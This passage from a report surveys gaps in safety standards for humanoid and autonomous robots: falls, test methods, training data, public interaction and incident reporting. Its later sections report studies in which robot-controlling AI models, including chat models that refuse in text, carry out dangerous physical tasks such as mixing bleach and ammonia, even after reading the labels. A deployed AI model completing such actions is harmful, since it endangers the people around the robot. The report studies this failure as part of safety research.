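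For now, manufacturers mainly keep dynamically stable robots away from people. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, every Digit robot the company has deployed works behind physical barriers. Agility learned from its earlier designs that a stop command alone is not enough. The robot fell over if it lost its connection to the external safety controller the company had added.

Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot that can intervene if the main software makes a bad decision. The robot now comes to a controlled stop before its power goes off, including when it loses communication. The company still didn't think this was enough to let people work beside the robot.

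Barriers must also withstand the impact of a falling robot. An Agility executive describes a walled enclosure of 10 by 20, presumably in feet, around each robot. A robot in the middle of a space 3 metres wide can hit the wall if it topples sideways. Enclosures of this size for 150 robots would take up about 2,800 square metres, which is why customers want to remove them.

Digit 5 is meant to work without barriers, and early access for customers is planned for the first half of 2027. It uses AI algorithms to detect people, and a separate safety controller triggers its response. The chipmaker NVIDIA is helping Agility check the safety software and AI components against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 before an outside body certifies them. None of these three documents sets specific requirements for a falling robot.

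Agility also plans to sell Digit 5 in the EU, where the outcome of the dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" could determine whether a notified body must assess the robot's built-in person detection.

### What incidents have shown

Humanoids fall in practice. At a trade fair in March 2025, a Digit that had been moving boxes collapsed face down onto the concrete floor and dropped its load, t3n reports. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall in August 2026 while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. A fall can thus also create an electrical or fire hazard, so people who pick up the robot need protection too.

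Other incidents were not caused by a loss of power. One humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China, without seriously hurting the child, and another danced out of control in a restaurant. Better balance would not have prevented either incident, because the robots moved their limbs too close to people. Both also happened among the public, where ISO 25785-1 will not apply.

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. This is weak evidence that the robots are safe near people, because many of those in industry have worked behind barriers. Many more people may soon encounter humanoids, as China alone produced over 40,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*.

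## Which gaps have standards bodies named for autonomous robots?

Falls are one of several problems that standards for autonomous robots leave open. Standards bodies and their members have also pointed to a lack of common tests, poorly described training data, and people's tendency to expect too much of robots that look human. Some of these points are the findings of a whole group, while others are one expert's opinion.

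### The IEEE study group and ASTM

The most detailed list comes from IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. Its robotics society announced a study group on humanoids in June 2024 and gave it a year to identify which existing standards apply, what is missing and what obstacles there might be, according to ANSI's *IEEE Announces Study Group to Focus on Humanoid Robots, Standards Needs* (2024).

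*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) came out in September 2025. Prather and Keller worked with more than a dozen other experts, and different people wrote each chapter. The group offers the report as a starting point for standards committees. They consider stability the main obstacle to using humanoids near people, and also cover classification and interaction with people.

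Aaron Prather, who led the group, is a director at the standards organisation ASTM International. In his ASTM presentation *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, he names three risks that current standards overlook: dynamic stability, emotional influence and untrained users. The presentation isn't independent confirmation of the IEEE findings, because Prather was responsible for both.

### Grading how much of a robot is learned

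The study group recommends classifying all robots by what they can do, instead of trying to define a humanoid. One of its example scales describes how far learned models determine a robot's behaviour:

- **Level 0:** The robot follows programmed rules and has no learned models.
- **Level 1:** Learned models do particular jobs, but engineers still program the overall behaviour.
- **Level 2:** A trained model plans the actions, and conventional software carries them out.
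- **Level 3:** The planning model keeps learning in use.
- **Level 4:** Learning covers everything from sensing to movement.

This scale doesn't show how much people's safety depends on learning. A palletising arm with a fixed program and a learned person detector would be level 1, although a worker could die if the detector failed. An arm whose movements all come from a learned model could be level 4, even if a conventional scanner protects everyone nearby. The usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469 are more helpful for judging this dependence. A follow-up committee is working on a classification standard, so the scale may change.

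### Common test methods

The study group found no standard way to measure the stability of balancing robots or to test it under realistic conditions. It suggests that ASTM and IEEE develop the measures and tests, and that ISO and IEC use them to set safety limits.

It also criticises existing requirements as too vague, describing the requirement for collaborative robots to identify people nearby as "not even close to defining a target success rate". This criticism is fair for the robot standards but less fair for the sensor specification IEC TS 62998-1, which sets a minimum probability that a sensor's decision is right.

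Even good tests can cover only a small part of what a general-purpose robot might do. Ten tasks, five floors, five loads, four kinds of disturbance and five light levels make 5,000 combinations. Trying each one 20 times, at five minutes a trial, would take nearly a year of non-stop testing. If the robot succeeded in all 20 trials of one combination, testers could say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 14% of the time under those conditions.

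The study group accepts this limit. It adds that nobody has proved that doing well in set tests means a humanoid will do well at real work. It therefore wants a second kind of evidence, a guarantee that the robot will perform the task safely where it is used. A controller might provide this by rejecting any step from which the robot couldn't recover its balance. The group expects such evidence to be harder to produce for complex controllers, including learned ones.

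Researchers haven't agreed on what to compare humanoids with, either. *Humanoids 2025 Workshop* (2025), held in Seoul, raised the question of whether to judge them against people or against other industrial robots. The choice matters because most people fall more often than performance level d would allow, which is less than one dangerous failure in about 114 years of operation.

### The quality of training data

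ISO lists 16 working groups in its robotics committee, ISO/TC 299. None has AI or machine learning in its title, though the committee exchanges documents with the ISO and IEC committee on AI. Working group 16, on humanoid robot datasets, comes closest. Its project on general requirements, ISO 26264-1, began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets*.

Several people who work on the draft argue in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) that it is needed because developers record data in incompatible ways, so data from one robot is of little use to another. A recording of an arm movement means little without a description of the robot's body, the task, the surroundings and the result. The paper gives their own view, not an official ISO finding.

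The sensors' clocks also have to agree. In one example the team cites, a timing difference of 849 milliseconds between two machines changed a speed estimate from 6.30 to 2.34 metres per second. A model trained on such data could greatly overestimate the time available to react.

The most important safety problem they describe is that developers have no common way to judge a dataset. A large dataset may consist mostly of easy tasks and leave out rare failures. Collecting more varied data is expensive. The team cites an estimate that an hour of real data for self-driving vehicles costs about $180, compared with $2.20 for simulated data.

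A data standard could make omissions easier to find. If every recording listed people's postures, a buyer could see that nobody in the data was crouching. But the team wants the standard to provide a common structure for describing data, which is different from setting a minimum quality.

Carole Franklin of A3 told ZDNet Korea that she expects the group to begin serious discussion of data criteria for making AI-based humanoids safe and reliable. This is one expert's expectation, but the published arguments for the draft are mainly about reusing data.

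### People who misread human-like robots

For its chapter on interaction, the study group collected 50 survey replies from experts and laypeople and used 12 interviews with non-engineers. All but one of the survey respondents thought a robot's appearance affects communication. The most common view was that a human-like body makes people overestimate the robot's movement, awareness, intelligence and reliability. People may also think the robot is safer to stand near than it is.

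For example, a worker might assume that a humanoid robot has seen them because its head is turned towards them, and step in front of it. The direction of the head may be unrelated to whether the robot's person detector has recognised anyone.

The survey measured what people believe about such mistakes, not how often they happen. Sárosi describes a study that gives those beliefs some support, in which people were more willing to trust a humanoid than a non-humanoid robot with valuables, personal information, pets or children. This trust could lead to accidents if the humanoid is no more capable.

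The study group wants manufacturers to match a robot's appearance to its real abilities. This will be difficult, because the same feature can make one person trust a robot and another distrust it. The respondents often wanted every humanoid to understand speech and gestures as well as a person does, which the group thinks may be too much for a minimum requirement.

### Untrained members of the public

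A shop can't teach its customers what a robot's flashing light means the way a factory can teach its workers, so the study group suggests that standards may need to set a common meaning for light signals. It also wants robots to combine lights, sounds and movements, so that people who can't see or hear well still notice a warning.

Emergency stops are another problem. If the only button is on the robot's body, someone has to touch a machine that may be moving dangerously or about to fall. The group suggests developing ways to stop it from a distance. Designers would also have to prevent misuse, since a passer-by could otherwise stop the robot in front of a fire exit.

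ISO 13482 and UL 3300 already cover robots among the public, so Prather's claim that standards overlook untrained users is too broad for service robots. It is more accurate for balancing robots, because ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces closed to the public. The study group wants stricter stability requirements for humanoids in public places but does not specify how often they may malfunction.

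### Incident reporting

The study group's summary of gaps doesn't include a common system for reporting accidents. The group's chapter on interaction mentions accident reports only as one possible response by a robot that has touched someone. No working group in ISO/TC 299 has incidents in its title either, although one could cover them under another heading.

Without shared reports, a manufacturer may never hear about an accident with a competitor's robot that has the same weakness. According to Sárosi, Zuo and colleagues analysed 303 accident reports and found seven recurring patterns, including unexpected activation and communication errors between sensors and controllers. Designers can use such patterns in a risk assessment. The reports alone don't give an accident rate, which also requires the number of hours robots worked without an accident.

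Reports of near misses would be useful too, but they need precise times. Liu and colleagues calculate that if a person and a robot approach each other at 2 metres per second, a timing uncertainty of 0.1 seconds makes the distance between them uncertain by 0.2 metres. An investigator might then be unable to tell whether the robot braked too late. A standard for robot data could require developers to record how accurate their clocks are.

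Governments may fill part of this gap. The EU's planned requirements for high-risk AI in machinery include reporting serious incidents, and the Chinese committee for humanoid standards wants an accident database.

### Robots that follow spoken instructions

A robot may also carry out an instruction exactly and still hurt someone. The study group's summary doesn't address this problem, which is becoming more important as people start to instruct robots in ordinary language.

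Such a robot turns speech into text and passes it, along with camera images, to a vision-language-action model. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from large collections of images and text, so it can already connect the word "bottle" with what a bottle looks like. They then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. In use, the model calculates a short series of movements, the robot carries them out, and the model repeats this with new images.

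Suppose someone asks a robot for water and it hands them a bottle of bleach. The bottle may have the same weight and shape as a water bottle, and the arm can move just as slowly and gently with either, so a safety controller that checks only speed, force and position would not stop the arm.

The recordings mainly teach the model how to complete tasks. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *HazardArena* that it is unclear whether the model's knowledge of objects also keeps it from doing something dangerous. For example, a robot can use the same movement to hand a baby a toy or a knife.

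### Experiments with harmful instructions

*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tests 13 robot models on harmful instructions, such as ones that could injure a hand or start a fire. A response counted as safe only if the model produced almost no movement. Ten model families failed every time under the strictest setting, and another, OpenVLA, failed in 95.67% of cases on average.

This test is strict because it counts even a small, harmless movement as unsafe. The results show that the models rarely refuse, but not how often they would complete the harmful task.

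Chen and colleagues also measured completion. To avoid giving a clumsy robot credit for safety when it had only failed to pick up the knife, they created pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement, one safe and one dangerous. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank either on a tray or on a cooktop. The full collection has 51 risky scenarios in seven categories, which the team based partly on ISO 13482.

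Researchers trained four models only on safe tasks and tested them on ten pairs of safe and dangerous tasks. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, one model completed the dangerous task in 39.6% of trials. Training with examples of refusal reduced this to 0.4%.

Even 0.4% could be too high for a large fleet. If 1,000 robots each received one dangerous instruction a week, about four of those instructions would be carried out weekly. The improvement may also be less reliable than it looks, because the models partly learned superficial patterns. They had trouble when the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded similar, as two white bottles might.

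General-purpose chat models can also control robots, and their developers have trained them to refuse harmful requests. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven such models still refuse when they control a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a power bank in water, and pouring bleach and ammonia into the same cup, which produces toxic gas. The table shows results from text requests and a simulated robot.

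| How the model received the task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| A user asked for written instructions | 73% |
| The model planned a robot's actions in text | 84% |
| The model wrote a program for the robot | 25% |
| The model saw camera pictures and moved the grippers | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| The model saw camera pictures and moved the joints | 19% |

Giving the models a list of objects made no real difference, so their failure to refuse wasn't just a failure to recognise the objects. With the same list, they refused the power bank task in 68 of 70 text samples but never when they moved the grippers.

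The team then tested six of the models on a real robot. The models refused in 18% of 612 trials when they controlled the grippers. Three of them also controlled the joints directly, and refused in 41% of those 252 trials. One model read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour in 18 of those 21. The models rarely refused in the middle of a task, even when a camera on the robot's wrist showed the object up close.

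The experiment has limits. Each task had only one wording, and another AI model judged the simulated trials. One of the five tasks was to stab a doll, which many people wouldn't consider harmful. But the large gap between text and action also appeared in tasks that could cause an explosion or a fire.

A manufacturer therefore can't treat a model's good behaviour in a chat as evidence of how a robot using it will behave. If the manufacturer relied on the model to protect people by refusing dangerous requests, those refusals would be part of a safety function, and the model would probably belong to technology class III, for which ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists no adequate methods. It would be safer to lock dangerous substances away from the robot. Ordinary software could also check a bottle's barcode before the robot hands it over, though this wouldn't help if someone had refilled the bottle with something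 else.

### What research has neglected

Standards committees need research to decide on tests and limits, but researchers have studied some questions more than others. Sárosi reviewed 121 peer-reviewed papers published in English from 2021 to 2025, selected from 3,973 records in three databases. Physical safety received the most attention, followed by ethical and social questions. Cybersecurity, reliable software and standards received less.

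Interest is growing quickly, with 50 of the papers appearing in 2025 before the search ended in October. But the number of papers on a problem doesn't show how well researchers understand it. They have studied falls extensively, yet manufacturers still place balancing robots behind barriers.

The neglected subjects can also affect people's physical safety. An attacker who tampers with a software update might switch off collision avoidance. Hardware can fail too. Sárosi describes an experiment in which Bodmann and colleagues exposed an AI chip to neutrons to imitate the long-term effects of natural radiation. The chip was running models trained by trial and error, and its error rate was up to 18 times higher than international reliability standards allow.

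Sárosi cites a review by Arents and colleagues of studies on robots working with people. More than half of the studies mentioned no specific safety standard, and a quarter reported no safety measures during their experiments. Standards committees may find such results hard to use because the researchers may not have measured what a standard requires.

### Work under way

Companies often name the lack of safety rules and standards as a barrier to using humanoids on a large scale, according to Sipes (2026) in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*. A technical report, R15.108, examines the challenges posed by robots that must balance to stay upright while ISO works on its standard.

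Few of the projects have a firm date. According to *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025), Prather expected humanoid standards to take another 18 to 36 months. Counting from September 2025, that would be between March 2027 and September 2028. The table's date for ISO 26264-1 assumes the same 36-month schedule as ISO 25785-1.

| Gap | Who named it | Work under way | Expected date |
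|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of robots | IEEE study group | Follow-up committee on a classification standard | Unknown |
| Safety of balancing robots | IEEE study group; Prather for ASTM | ISO 25785-1 | About May 2028 |
| Common test methods | IEEE study group | Draft ISO 18646-5 on how legged robots move | Unknown |
| Success rate for detecting people | IEEE study group | International Standard based on IEC TS 62998-1 | September 2027 |
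| Description and quality of training data | Liu and colleagues, as members of ISO's dataset group | ISO 26264-1 | Perhaps early 2029 |
| Misreading of human-like robots | IEEE study group | China's proposed standard on ethical design | Unknown |
| Untrained members of the public | IEEE study group; Prather for ASTM | Revision of ISO 13482, though not specific to humanoids | In final approval in June 2026 |
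| Incident reporting | Not in the IEEE group's summary | EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 |
| Harmful instructions | Researchers, including Chen and colleagues | Experiments on refusal training | Unknown |
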